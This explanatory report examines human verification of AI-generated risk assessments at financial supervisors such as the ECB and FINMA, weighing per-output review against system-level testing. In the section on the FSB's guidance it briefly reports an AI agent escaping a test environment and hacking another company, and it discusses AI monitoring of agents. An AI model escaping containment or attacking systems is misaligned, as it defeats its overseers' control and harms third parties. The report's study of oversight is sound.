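# Human verification of AI-generated risk assessments in financial supervision

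## How supervisors assess financial risk and where AI enters

Financial supervision is the continuing oversight of banks, insurers, payment firms and securities markets by public authorities such as the European Central Bank (ECB) and the UK Financial Conduct Authority. An authority collects information from the firms it supervises, judges how likely each one is to fail, break rules or cause harm, and acts on that judgement. A risk assessment consists of the judgement and the reasons for it. The authority's analysts prepare the assessment, and a decision-maker, who may be an official, a committee or a board, adopts any formal measure that follows.

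Authorities have for years used technology, known as suptech, for this work. More recently they have added artificial intelligence (AI) that summarises documents, flags risky firms and drafts parts of assessments. The outputs are sometimes wrong, so somebody has to check them. Verification means checking a particular output against the evidence before relying on it. Validation means testing the AI system as a whole, before and during use, to learn how often it errs and in what ways. Verification matters most for material outputs, which are those that could change what the authority concludes about a firm or does to it. A statement that a bank has enough cash to survive a month of withdrawals is nearly always material, while a rough translation of a news article rarely is.

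### From returns to a rating

No authority has the staff to examine everything a bank does. The World Bank paper *AI for Risk-Based Supervision* (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual response, risk-based supervision, in which an authority spends most of its staff time on the activities most likely to cause trouble. The method depends on identifying those activities correctly. It also involves a lot of routine work, because analysts must collect data, validate and cross-check it, and ask the firm for whatever is missing before they can interpret a trend or propose a remedy. Dohotaru and colleagues expect AI to take over most of these simpler tasks.

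The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) describes how it assesses the large euro-area banks it supervises directly. The 2025 round covered 105 banks, according to European Newsroom's *ECB finds big eurozone banks robust but warns of geopolitical risks* (2025). Each bank has a team of analysts from the ECB and national authorities. Every year the team reviews the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital (such as bad loans, market losses and operational failures) and its risks to liquidity, meaning its ability to pay what it owes on time.

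Supervisors assess risk using two kinds of material. Banks file returns, which are tables of figures in a standard format. Analysts also gather a large amount of text from internal audit reports, risk policies, board papers, inspection findings and news.

The assessment then runs in three phases. Analysts first gather the data and decide which risks are large enough to matter. Software computes a preliminary "anchor" score for the level of risk, using fixed indicators and thresholds. Finally, the analysts study the wider evidence and may raise or lower the score within a set range, recording their reasons each time, which the ECB calls constrained judgement. Scores run from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), with pluses and minuses on 2 and 3, and the separate scores feed into an overall rating of the bank's viability.

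In *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, Oprica and Bobeică (2026) found that euro-area analysts use judgement when combining the components of a score. They adjust the weights to reflect qualitative information, which smooths out swings in the overall score. Much of that information is in documents, which the newer AI tools process.

A poor rating can be expensive. Every bank must hold capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The ECB can add a bank-specific capital requirement, demand more liquid assets, restrict dividends or parts of the business, and order more frequent reporting. The ECB (2025) reported an average overall score of 2.5 for the 2025 round, and overall capital requirements and guidance of 15.6% for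 2026.

### One assessment, from return to letter

A hypothetical example shows where errors can occur. A bank's return lists €10 billion of cash and bonds that it could use in a crisis, against €8 billion of payments it might have to make. An internal audit report notes, deep in an annex, that €3 billion of the bonds already serve as collateral for other borrowing. The bank therefore has only €7 billion available, €1 billion less than it might have to pay.

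The error begins in the return, which lists the pledged bonds as free, and it need not be deliberate. Dohotaru and colleagues trace much poor supervisory data to unclear reporting standards, weak data governance and misunderstandings between business and IT departments. They add that many authorities still collect data by email.

Software now correctly calculates an anchor score of 2 from the return, but the input is wrong. Even with a correct input, the score would be rough, because the ECB chose indicators and thresholds simple enough to apply to banks with very different businesses. The ECB tests them against later outcomes and updates them, but a simple indicator cannot reflect everything specific to one bank.

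An analyst then asks a language model to summarise several hundred pages of the bank's liquidity documents. The summary gives the €10 billion figure and cites the right page. Every sentence matches its source, but the summary leaves out the audit remark.

The ECB sets no mechanical rule for scoring whether a bank's liquidity is adequate; analysts weigh the evidence as a whole. An analyst who trusts the summary will confirm the 2, while one who opens the audit report will find the pledged bonds, raise the score and perhaps propose a liquidity requirement. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is known as automation bias. It would be easy to make that mistake here because the summary agrees with the anchor score, but the agreement adds very little evidence, since both rest on the same faulty figure.

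Errors can also enter the written rationale. If the analyst uses AI to draft it, the draft may change "management expects to free the collateral by June" to "the bank has freed the collateral", which would present management's expectation as a finding.

Before the result is final, the team presents its draft conclusions to the bank's management. For a formal decision, the bank has a right to be heard, the ECB's Supervisory Board proposes a complete draft, and the draft is adopted unless the Governing Council objects. These steps catch false criticisms better than missed weaknesses. A bank will dispute a false criticism, but it has much less reason to point out a weakness that the authority has overlooked. Board members are also unlikely to notice the omission, because they mostly work from the draft and its rationale, which don't mention the weakness.

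Since the 2025 round, a bank with a low and stable risk profile, which the ECB defines as a stable combined score of 3+ or better, may receive an operational letter instead of a formal decision, provided the ECB imposes no new requirements. The decision-making bodies do not adopt these letters, and the review is simpler. This makes sense for banks that really are low-risk. But in the invented case, a missed weakness that keeps the bank's score low could mean that fewer people review its file. The score also helps determine how closely the authority examines the bank the following year, so the mistake may last.

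### Predictive and generative tools

AI in such a process falls into two broad types. The first is predictive models, which score or flag cases. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes the technique behind them, machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal settings to fit past data and then predicts outcomes for new cases. One common method, the random forest, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by asking a series of questions about their characteristics. The Central Bank of Brazil's ADAM, for example, identifies borrowers on whom lenders have probably understated their expected losses. The central bank can then require the lender to set more money aside.

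Generative models produce text. A large language model, the type behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict a plausible next word, which lets it summarise, compare, translate and draft. Some text tools are not generative. The US Federal Reserve's LEX, for instance, helps analysts find relevant passages across millions of files, and the ECB has its own text-analysis tools.

Predictive models and generated summaries need different checks. A predictive model produces the same kind of output for many firms, so an authority can later count how often it was right. A generated summary is a one-off piece of prose, and its errors are in its content. Most of them fall into four kinds.

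| Error | Meaning | Supervisory example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A tool flags a risk that does not exist | A model flags a sound bank for understated loan losses because it has just bought an unusual set of loans |
| Missed risk | A tool fails to flag a risk that does exist | A model rates a lender as safe a month before it runs out of cash |
| Hallucination | A fluent AI statement is false or has no support in its sources | A summary states that the board approved a plan which, in the minutes, it postponed |
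| Omission | An AI output leaves out a relevant fact | A summary of an audit report does not mention the pledged bonds |

If an authority lowers the threshold at which a model flags a firm, it will miss fewer troubled firms but waste more time on healthy ones. In banks' own rule-based systems for detecting money laundering, false alarms commonly make up 95% or more of alerts, according to the BIS. Better data and methods can reduce both kinds of error. In Project Aurora, a BIS trial on synthetic data, models that analysed whole networks of payments detected up to three times as many complex laundering schemes as the traditional rules, with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

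Hallucination is harder to remove. The BIS expects it to become less common as models improve but doubts that developers can eliminate it, because a model trained to produce the most plausible next word will sometimes produce a plausible falsehood. An analyst can detect a hallucination by checking a summary's claims against the documents it cites, but this check won't reveal what the summary left out.

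### What authorities do with generative AI

The most detailed account of generative AI in supervision comes from the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the BIS. For *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) surveyed members of the institute's suptech network between January and March 2025. Of the 42 authorities that answered, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, including 12 already using it. The results did not differ markedly between rich and emerging economies. The network exists to exchange experience on suptech, so its members are probably keener on such tools than the average authority.

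Most of the applications fell into three groups. One of these, basic document processing, covers drafting and editing inspection reports, decision documents and letters to firms, as well as summarising or translating news and regulatory filings. Most of the tools in use were in this group, and many were public products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Responsibility for these tools is split between the developer, which is the company that trains the underlying model, and the deployer, which is the authority that uses the system.

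Knowledge management means helping analysts search the authority's own rules and past decisions. The typical tool is a chatbot that retrieves relevant passages from a document library and writes an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Several authorities were building chatbots that cite the passages they use. One was training its chatbot on past rulings in disputes between financial firms and their customers, so that similar cases would get similar treatment.

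Document review tools go further by comparing a firm's documents with the rules, or with other information, and offering an assessment. Most experiments concerned knowledge management and document review. Three of Prenio's examples of document review are close to an analyst's core work.

One authority was developing a tool to analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings, which analysts study to judge whether a board really challenges its managers. The tool was meant to show how far each director dominates the discussion, map the topics and the range of opinions, track changes in each director's engagement from meeting to meeting, and assess the bank's reputational risk. Security was the main obstacle at the time, since board minutes are highly sensitive. Minutes are also edited records, so a director who says little in them may have said a good deal at the meeting.

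Another authority built an application to handle the large volume of assurance reports it receives from payment firms each year. The firms' external auditors write these reports, in formats that range from scanned pages to presentation slides. The application converts the pages into machine-readable text, then a language model summarises the content by topic and grades how well each firm complies with the rules. The results appear on a dashboard and help staff choose which firms to examine next and which should face enforcement. A wrong grade could therefore lead staff to investigate a compliant firm or overlook one that has broken the rules.

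The remaining example concerns recovery plans, in which large banks explain how they would restore their finances after a severe shock. One authority was developing a tool that checks whether a plan contains the required elements, classifies them against set criteria, gives a rationale for each finding and marks points for further review. Analysts receive the output as an Excel file and make the final evaluation themselves. A standard assessment template helps guide the model because the plans vary so much in form. The template has limits, however, because a plan can contain every required element and still be unworkable.

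Respondents named user acceptance and inaccurate information as the main difficulties in fitting such tools into supervision. Prenio expects both problems to grow as authorities move to more complex uses.

### How far adoption has gone

Newer surveys show much wider use, though they measure different things. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that 25.7% of 35 institutions reported no AI use. That leaves 74.3%, or 26 institutions, using AI, although the article says "more than 75%", compared with 24.2% a year earlier. The samples are small, however. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* (2025) covered 33 institutions, and if the group changed between the two years, part of the rise may come from who answered. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026) found that summarising and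 preparing documents was the most common use, and that 45.7% of respondents also used AI for data analysis.

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 130 authorities how mature their use of AI was. Of these, 8% described it as very limited, 40% were exploring, 33% were running pilots, 18% were scaling up and 2% said that AI was transforming their work. In advanced economies, 31% were scaling up, compared with 9% in emerging and developing ones. For supervision and inspection, 24% were piloting or had fully deployed a tool, but only 5% had fully deployed one. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to the news site PYMNTS.

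Figures for generative AI alone are lower still. The *State of SupTech Report 2025*, a study of 148 authorities cited by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues writing for S&P Global, found that 36% called generative AI not yet applicable to their work, 30% were exploring it, 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployment and 2% had sustained deployment. AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using tools, were mostly still experimental.

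These results conflict less than they appear to, because the surveys may classify the same authority differently. An authority where a few analysts summarise filings with a chatbot counts as a user in Central Banking's benchmark but may well count as "exploring" in the Cambridge survey. Some published figures also need careful reading. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* states in its summary that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging ones use AI-powered suptech, but its body gives those percentages for suptech of any kind. The results suggest that supervisors have quickly adopted AI to help handle documents, but that it is still uncommon as a fixed part of the supervisory process.

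Seventy percent of authorities named hallucinations and unreliable outputs among the top risks of AI in finance, according to the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the summary of the Cambridge survey (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The report also found that 65% of authorities have internal workflows built on outside companies' models.

### From optional tool to required step

In most of the authorities that Prenio found using generative AI, analysts used it at their own discretion. Only one authority had a tool that was necessary to complete a supervisory process. Some authorities expected generative AI to give them more accurate information, even though inaccuracy was one of the difficulties respondents cited most. Prenio suggests this may be because people worry less about hallucination when a tool supplements an analyst's own work than when it is built into the process.

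The distinction is justified because, when a summary is optional, analysts can still read the documents as usual and catch errors in the summary. Once the summary is a required step, the authority will be tempted to cut back on that reading, since it bought the tool to save time. Analysts would then have one chance instead of two to notice the pledged bonds in the invented case.

When supervisors are required to use an AI tool, its errors can recur across many banks, whereas one analyst's misreading affects one bank. A tool that wrongly assesses a certain kind of collateral will do so at every bank that uses that collateral, and supervisors may mistake the consistency for reliability. If the tool is also used to select which firms receive attention, as with the payment firms' dashboard, its misses are hard to discover because nobody examines the firms it didn't flag.

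It therefore matters whether the authority puts a human in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect, as the analysts do with the recovery-plan tool. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Monitoring takes less work than reviewing each output, but an omission triggers no alert for the person to respond to.

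Optional use of an AI tool is not necessarily safer than required use. A required tool has a known place in the process, so the authority can test it, record its outputs and say who must check them. Casual use of a public chatbot may not be recorded in the file. If an analyst relies on one every day for a year, it may in practice become a required step without anyone deciding that it should be.

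## The view that the responsible supervisor must check every material output

One view is that the analyst responsible for a firm must personally check every AI output that could change the authority's conclusions, and must understand the evidence well enough to defend those conclusions without the tool. The ECB is the most prominent authority to hold this view. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), which supervises banks, insurers and asset managers, takes a similar position.

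Pedro Machado, an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, said in a speech in Lisbon in October 2025 that the ECB keeps human understanding and judgement at the heart of any material output that affects banks, and "not merely 'in the loop'" (Machado 2025, *Artificial intelligence and supervision*). An analyst who glances at a draft and clicks "approve" is in the loop, so Machado's standard is higher. He did not describe a procedure that would meet it, but he probably meant that the analyst reaches the conclusion and the AI supplies material for it.

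### Why the ECB wants a person to judge

Machado argued that supervision has no well-defined target function to optimise. A target function is a formula that scores every possible result, so a program can search for the action that scores highest. A chess program has one because the rules define a win. If an authority raises a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the bank becomes less likely to fail but may also lend less, and there is no agreed formula for weighing the lower risk against the lost lending. Later events may not show whether the increase was worthwhile, since a bank that survives might have survived without the extra capital.

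This makes it hard to prove a tool's overall judgement right by counting its past successes. In *Evidence-based supervision* (2025), Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, calls a related difficulty the "risk assessment paradox": many analytical tools rely on past data, so they may become less useful just when an authority most needs to look ahead.

The argument has limits. Many of the tasks AI does for an analyst have a right answer, such as copying a figure from a bank's return into a summary, and an authority can measure how often a tool gets them wrong. Human judgement has no target function either, so the lack of one does not show that analysts judge well. But without a target function, somebody must weigh competing aims, and a public authority needs a person who can answer for the choice.

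Machado's other reason is that language models can produce output that is "wrong but confident", which he called outright dangerous in supervision. A junior analyst who is unsure of a figure will often say so, and a colleague then knows what to check. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so an analyst using the model has to go back to the evidence even when the text looks fine.

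### What the ECB's tools do

The ECB set up a technology division for banking supervision in 2020. McCaul (2024), then a member of the Supervisory Board, wrote in *From data to decisions* that the ECB had developed 14 applications and platforms in the three years to early 2024, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national authorities. Five of the tools show how the ECB divides the work.

| Tool | What it does | What people still have to decide |
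|---|---|---|
| Athena | Searches millions of pages, summarises key points and shows its sources | What the documents imply about the bank |
| Heimdall | Translates questionnaires about people whom banks appoint to senior posts, and highlights relevant passages | Whether the person is suitable |
| Delphi | Brings market indicators and social media information together on a dashboard to give early signs of risk | Whether a signal reflects a real problem |
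| Medusa | Helps inspectors and analysts search and analyse documents about supervisory findings and measures | How serious a weakness is and what the bank must do about it |
| Navi | Draws networks of ownership and funding between companies | Whether trouble at one company could spread to another |

Heimdall handles the most common kind of case. When a bank appoints a director, the ECB must judge whether that person is "fit and proper", considering matters such as experience, reputation and conflicts of interest. These assessments made up 48.8% of the ECB's 2,549 supervisory decisions in 2025, or about 1,240 (ECB, 2026). Machado stressed that Heimdall does not make decisions and only does preparatory work, so that supervisors can concentrate on complex cases. But if a candidate mentions an old lawsuit in vague terms and Heimdall fails to highlight the answer, an analyst who reads only the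 highlighted passages has left part of the judgement to the tool.

Machado does not see human checking as a reason to use less AI. He said the largest benefit of these tools is deeper analysis, because analysts can read far more and connect more sources, and that time savings come second. He also expects more consistent results across banks when analysts ask the same question of the same data and can trace the answer.

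### The safeguards

According to Machado, the ECB ties its systems to authoritative sources, and the evidence should always be one click away. A tool's reasoning must be available to the analyst whether the tool proposes a paragraph for a letter or flags a risk. Every AI use case must also go through an internal operational risk assessment, even prototypes in the Virtual Lab, a cloud workspace where supervisors and data scientists build tools together. Machado said most of the ECB's uses fall outside the highest risk categories of the EU's AI Act but still need good governance.

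The source links help an analyst catch hallucinations but not omissions. To find the pledged bonds in the invented case, she would have to open a document that the summary gave her no reason to open.

Explainability is harder to define. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a later speech about banks' own use of AI, Machado (2026) said that technical documentation is not enough. Decision-makers must understand what drives a model's outputs, while risk managers must be able to challenge them, auditors to review them independently, and senior managers to take responsibility for their use. He also noted that the large general-purpose models behind generative AI are not fully transparent to their users.

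The ECB could apply the same explainability standard to itself, and predictive tools would probably meet it more easily than text tools. A model that flags a bank can often show which indicators raised the score. A language model can generate an explanation of its summary, but the analyst has to check that text too. For text tools, the workable form of explainability is therefore that an analyst can trace each claim to a document.

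The operational risk assessment can stop the ECB from using an insecure or unsuitable tool, but an analyst can't use it to check whether a particular summary is correct.

### From search tools to agents in 2026

The ECB has since used its tools for more of the work. In its report on 2025, the ECB said it had upgraded Athena with large language models. Assistants for data queries and document reviews were already available, and the ECB was developing a broad set of others. By September 2026, the programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026) included a session on Athena assistants subtitled "Purpose-built agents for every supervisory task". The same month, a Greek news report, iefimerida.gr's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), described ECB supervision as turning to AI to compare findings and supervisory measures across the system.

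The stated principle has hardly changed. McCaul wrote in 2024 that human judgement and expertise would always be key to a reliable outcome, and Machado's wording in 2025 was, if anything, firmer. Grant Thornton's undated conference summary, *Responsible AI in Banking*, reports from an ECB keynote that the ECB is investing in AI agents to raise productivity and retrieve knowledge, while human experts remain responsible for supervisory decisions. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views*, prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers in November 2026, described digital tools as an important means of making supervision more efficient, effective and risk-based.

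The same principle now has to cover tools that come closer to the judgement itself. In 2024, McCaul's examples of generative AI were answering questions about methodology and turning plain-language queries into code. Comparing measures across banks is more delicate because it can change what seems reasonable to the analyst, who still makes the decision. If a tool shows that nine similar banks received a mild measure, the analyst may hesitate to propose a severe one for the tenth, even if the tenth is different. With agents, the analyst may also see only the final result of a chain of steps, which is a problem for those who want agents to prepare work for human approval.

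### FINMA's version

FINMA's chair, Marlene Amstad, described a generative AI tool that follows the same principle but adds a layer of checking. FINMA is developing the tool to flag passages worth a closer look in the growing number of documents staff must read before an on-site inspection. One model proposes anomalies, an independent model checks each one against the text, and the inspector sees only those that pass. Amstad (2026), in *The Global State of SupTech*, said that the tool never decides or acts by itself, and that judgement and responsibility stay with FINMA's staff. In June 2026 it was still a proof of concept.

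The extra model should keep inspectors from investigating invented problems. But it can't recover a passage the first model missed, and it may discard a genuine warning. FINMA also trained the tool on patterns from past inspections, so the tool will probably be best at finding the kinds of problem inspectors have found before. Inspectors would still need to read some of the passages it did not flag.

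FINMA already uses AI elsewhere. It explained in its 2025 annual report that its AI assistants mainly help with time-consuming tasks such as summarising public information, and that it uses automated text analysis where the data's classification permits. In cases of suspected insider trading, AI also helps staff judge whether news was important enough to move the share price, so they can sort cases faster.

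The principle is harder to apply to that sorting than to the inspection tool. When staff drop a case because the news seems unimportant, the AI's output may have settled the outcome, even though the AI made no formal decision. If staff must check every material output, they have to check the cases they are about to drop as carefully as the ones they pursue.

Both authorities hold the firms they supervise to a similar standard. The law firm VISCHER quotes FINMA's guidance that firms cannot delegate responsibility for decisions to AI or third parties, and Machado told banks that AI "does not dilute responsibility". An authority that adopted AI-written assessments without understanding them would fail to meet the standard it sets for those firms.

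### The argument in three steps

These statements rest on an argument that neither authority spells out in full. The argument is that an authority must give reasons for what it does to a firm, and that those reasons must be someone's own, so that person must understand the evidence.

**An authority must give reasons.** A bank that has to hold more capital needs to know why, so that it can fix the weakness or contest the decision, and the law often requires reasons. This step is strongest for formal decisions. It has some support in internal work, since the ECB makes analysts record their reasons whenever they adjust an anchor score. It is weakest where an authority does nothing. Few authorities tell a firm why they did not inspect it, although missing a risk often means not inspecting the firm.

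The reasons given for a risk score must be the reasons someone had for assigning it. Suppose an analyst raises a bank's risk score because its deposits come from a few large customers, then asks a language model to draft the rationale. The draft attributes the higher score to poor collateral management, which is also in the file, and the analyst lets it stand. The letter to the bank now gives a reason that played no part in the score. The bank spends a year improving its collateral management and doesn't understand why its score hasn't changed.

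A possible objection is that people in large institutions routinely rely on reasoning they have not checked. Of the ECB's decisions in 2025, heads of work units adopted 1,395 under delegated powers. The other 1,154 went to the Governing Council, generally based on a draft from the Supervisory Board, which met 16 times that year. No board member could have worked through the evidence behind every draft, so members had to rely on analysts' reasoning, and it is fair to ask why analysts may not rely on a model's in the same way.

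The best reply is that the board can question the analyst about what she read, what she skipped and what would change her mind, and she is accountable for her answers. A model will also answer such questions, but its answers may not describe what actually produced the draft. So the step survives in a weaker form. Someone in the chain must have worked through the evidence, even if not everyone who adopts the decision has, and the analyst is usually the only candidate.

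The responsible supervisor must understand the evidence, because someone who can't follow it can't defend the conclusion or notice when new facts undermine it. But analysts have never read everything. They rely on colleagues' inspection reports and software-calculated ratios, and risk-based supervision consists largely of deciding what not to read. A realistic standard is that the analyst understands the evidence the conclusion depends on and has good grounds to think that nothing important is missing.

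AI makes the second part of that standard harder to meet, because the reader of a summary does not know what the tool left out, whereas an analyst who skims a file knows roughly which parts she skipped. To meet the standard, the summary's reader has to read some of the file as well, which uses up part of the time the tool was supposed to save.

The argument gives a good reason to make someone who understands the evidence responsible for each material conclusion. It can't establish that this person will notice the AI's mistakes, which has to be tested in experiments on reviewers.

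### Will analysts keep the skill to challenge AI?

The view depends on analysts being able to tell when a tool is wrong, and regular use of the tool may weaken that ability. Machado himself warned of a real risk of deskilling, in which people routinely accept AI output and eventually lose the ability to challenge it critically. The ECB's answer is targeted training, communities in which developers share good practice, sandboxes where teams can experiment safely, and a culture of respectful mutual challenge. In 2025 it also expanded its digital training for supervisors, developers and leaders to cover AI.

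These measures address only part of the problem. A course on AI can teach an analyst that language models hallucinate, but to spot the pledged bonds she needs to know how banks use collateral and where an internal auditor is likely to mention it. People learn that largely by working through files. Machado wants supervisors to spend less time assembling information and more time challenging conclusions. That probably makes sense for an experienced analyst, but a new recruit who does less of the assembling may never learn enough to challenge the conclusions well.

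Mutual challenge helps most when colleagues have looked at different evidence. If three team members have all read the same Athena summary, they can argue at length about its implications without discovering what it omits. An authority could reduce this risk by having one member read the original documents first, or by asking new analysts to complete some assessments without AI. Machado mentioned neither practice and gave no figures on whether the ECB's training preserves the skill in question.

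The ECB is also about to rely more heavily on that skill. The ECB (2025) says in its reform agenda that it is empowering the teams responsible for individual banks to exercise judgement and focus on the most important risks, while digital tools free up resources. If deskilling occurs, it will affect the same teams to which the ECB has just given more discretion.

### Which outputs are material?

Machado applied his standard to "any material output that affects banks" but did not define "material", so it is unclear how much checking the view requires. Nobody would ask an analyst to verify every translated news headline, but an authority under pressure could call almost any output preparatory rather than material and check very little.

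The ECB already sorts its work by importance in other ways. Its main supervisory IT system now tiers supervisory measures, so staff can prioritise severe findings and handle less critical ones more simply. Its delegation rules let heads of work units adopt many decisions without sending them to the Governing Council. But both methods classify findings or decisions, and AI is often used much earlier. A faulty AI summary may therefore lead an analyst to label a serious finding minor.

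Even a definition of materiality based on what an output could change is hard to apply before checking the output. A summary that reports no liquidity problem seems to change nothing, but it becomes material once someone finds an audit remark it left out, and the analyst can't know about the omission without checking.

A better approach is to classify uses of AI, rather than individual outputs, as material. Machado suggested something similar for banks when he asked them to assess material AI use cases before deploying them. An authority could decide beforehand that any summary used in a liquidity score is material, whatever it reports, while a translation for background reading is not. Analysts would then have no discretion over whether to check reassuring outputs, which they are most likely to skip.

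Requiring the responsible supervisor to check every material output would put more outputs under review, and staff time is short. According to *Audit of the use of artificial intelligence in supervision* (Swiss Federal Audit Office, EFK, 2025), FINMA had an average of 695 staff in 2024 for about 30,000 financial institutions and products, or roughly 43 for each employee. The ratio is crude, because many of those products need little attention and many employees are not analysts. However, in a survey by the international body of securities regulators, cited by Amstad, only 4% of authorities rated cutting headcount a high or critical priority for suptech, against 91% for efficiency and effectiveness. An authority that keeps its staff can spend some of the hours AI saves on checking AI outputs, provided it does not fill those hours with additional cases.

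## The view that testing the whole system matters more than reviewing each output

An authority could use the time its analysts spend reviewing outputs to test its AI tools instead. Supporters of this approach argue that an authority learns more from running a tool on several hundred past cases and counting the mistakes than from asking analysts to reread outputs one at a time. They want the authority to validate each system before use, monitor it afterwards and name one person who is accountable for it. Most would keep some human review, but they consider it a weak control on its own.

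An analyst who reviews outputs one at a time is likely to miss patterns in the errors. Suppose a summarising tool ignores remarks in annexes, and this spoils one summary in fifty. An analyst responsible for two or three banks may go months without seeing the problem, and would probably take it for a one-off if she did. Someone who tests the tool on 500 files will find about ten bad summaries and may notice what they have in common. A tester can also examine cases that no analyst would otherwise open, such as the firms a model did not flag.

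### What the officials said about firms

In May 2026, officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, questioned keeping a human in the loop as a way to govern AI. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported their suggestion that retaining overall accountability matters more. They were talking about AI at the firms that authorities supervise, not the authorities' own tools.

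Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar argument the following month in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous agents, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". Her examples were agents that trade securities or shop on a consumer's behalf. In 2024 she had left the question open, saying, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, that the Bank should consider where it could accept automated decisions and where firms should keep a person involved. She also cited a survey in which only a third of the responding firms said they fully understood the AI they used. A person who approves the outputs of a system their firm doesn't understand will struggle to explain why an output is wrong.

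The FSB published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in June 2026. The draft distinguished six models of human oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight*. For agents, the FSB favoured "human-in-command", in which people set the limits of an agent's autonomy but do not approve individual decisions. Because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and err at any of them, the FSB expected that firms would sometimes need a second AI system to monitor the first and alert a person.

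The final version, published in October, partly returned to human approval. The FSB called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", saying that agents "do not reason like humans". In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, which made policymakers more nervous.

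So the FSB does not want firms to replace review with testing. Its advice is also voluntary. The FSB (2026) called the 12 practices in its draft a menu that financial institutions could choose from.

Some firms had already made a similar case to the Bank of England at three meetings in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole AI systems and limiting what they can do. Firms have a commercial interest in cheaper checks. But they were as sceptical of traditional validation as of human review, because validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which nobody can fully do for a large language model.

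### Whether the argument carries over to authorities

Breeden's argument depends on volume and speed. A large bank's payment agents could act millions of times a day, while the ECB took 2,549 supervisory decisions in 2025. People can read that many decisions, so nothing in her remarks suggests that an authority should stop doing so. But if each decision drew on 20 AI outputs, such as summaries, flags and comparisons, the ECB would have about 51,000 outputs to check in a year, and its problem would start to resemble the one firms have.

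Authorities also get less feedback than lenders. A lender with 100,000 loans soon learns which borrowers stopped paying and can compare this with its model's predictions. The ECB directly supervises far fewer banks, few of them fail, and a bank's survival is weak evidence that its risk assessment was right. An authority can therefore test the accuracy of a tool's document summaries much more easily than the accuracy of its predictions of trouble.

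Banks have a supervisor who can examine their testing. An authority mostly examines its own, which is one argument for bringing in outside auditors.

If 40 analysts at a supervisory authority each approve summaries from the same tool, each is accountable only for her own file. The authority, like a bank, therefore needs someone who is accountable for the tool itself and has the power to fix it or switch it off.

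The case for system testing is therefore strong for heavily used preparatory tools, such as one that highlights passages in questionnaires or grades payment firms' audit reports, but much weaker for the rare and difficult judgement of whether a particular bank is viable. This division may change, because Breeden also wants AI to transform how central banks assess risk. She described agents that combine many kinds of data to work out how things could go wrong, perhaps using a simulated copy of the financial system. Nobody can check a simulated crisis against a source page, so an authority would have to rely mainly on tests of the simulator.

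### How an authority validates a tool

The first step is to define the task narrowly enough that two people could agree whether the tool has done it. "Summarise the bank's liquidity documents" is too vague to test, but "List every statement that reduces the assets the bank could use in a crisis" is specific enough. A tool given that task would fail if it left out the pledged bonds in the invented case.

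The authority also has to decide what counts as the system. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record an expert group's discussion of how the UK's rules on model risk apply to prompts and retrieval layers as well as to the model itself. A retrieval layer selects the passages the model reads. If it fails to fetch the audit annex, even an excellent model will miss the remark, so the authority should test the parts together.

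Next, the authority builds a test set of past cases with answers from experts. For a text tool, the experts read each file and list the facts that a good summary must contain. The tool's developers must not see these cases, or they may tune it to the test. The set also needs many files with real problems, since a tool that misses every problem will still do well on files that have none.

The authority then runs the tool and counts missed risks and false alarms separately. Suppose it has 1,000 past assessments of payment firms, and experts judged that 40 of the firms had serious weaknesses. A predictive model gives each firm a score, and the authority can set the score at which the model flags a firm.

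| Setting | Weak firms missed (of 40) | Sound firms flagged (of 960) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 10 | 96 | 89.4% |
| Low threshold | 4 | 240 | 75.6% |
| Flag nobody | 40 | 0 | 96.0% |

Flagging no firms gives the highest overall accuracy but finds none of the weak ones, so the authority should choose between the two thresholds. Moving from the high threshold to the low one finds six more weak firms but adds 144 unnecessary reviews, or 24 for each extra weak firm. The authority should pick the low threshold if missing a weak firm does more harm than 24 unnecessary reviews. A senior official should make and record that policy judgement instead of leaving it to whoever configures the software.

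These rates are uncertain. The high threshold missed 10 of the 40 weak firms in the test, or 25%, but with so few weak firms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 41%.

A language model that writes summaries usually has no such threshold, but its instructions have a similar effect. If the authority tells it to report anything that might be relevant to liquidity, it will probably omit less but include more irrelevant material.

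### What a clean sample can show

Once a tool is in use, the authority can draw outputs at random and have experts check them thoroughly. Even if the experts find no errors in 300 outputs, the tool may still make some.

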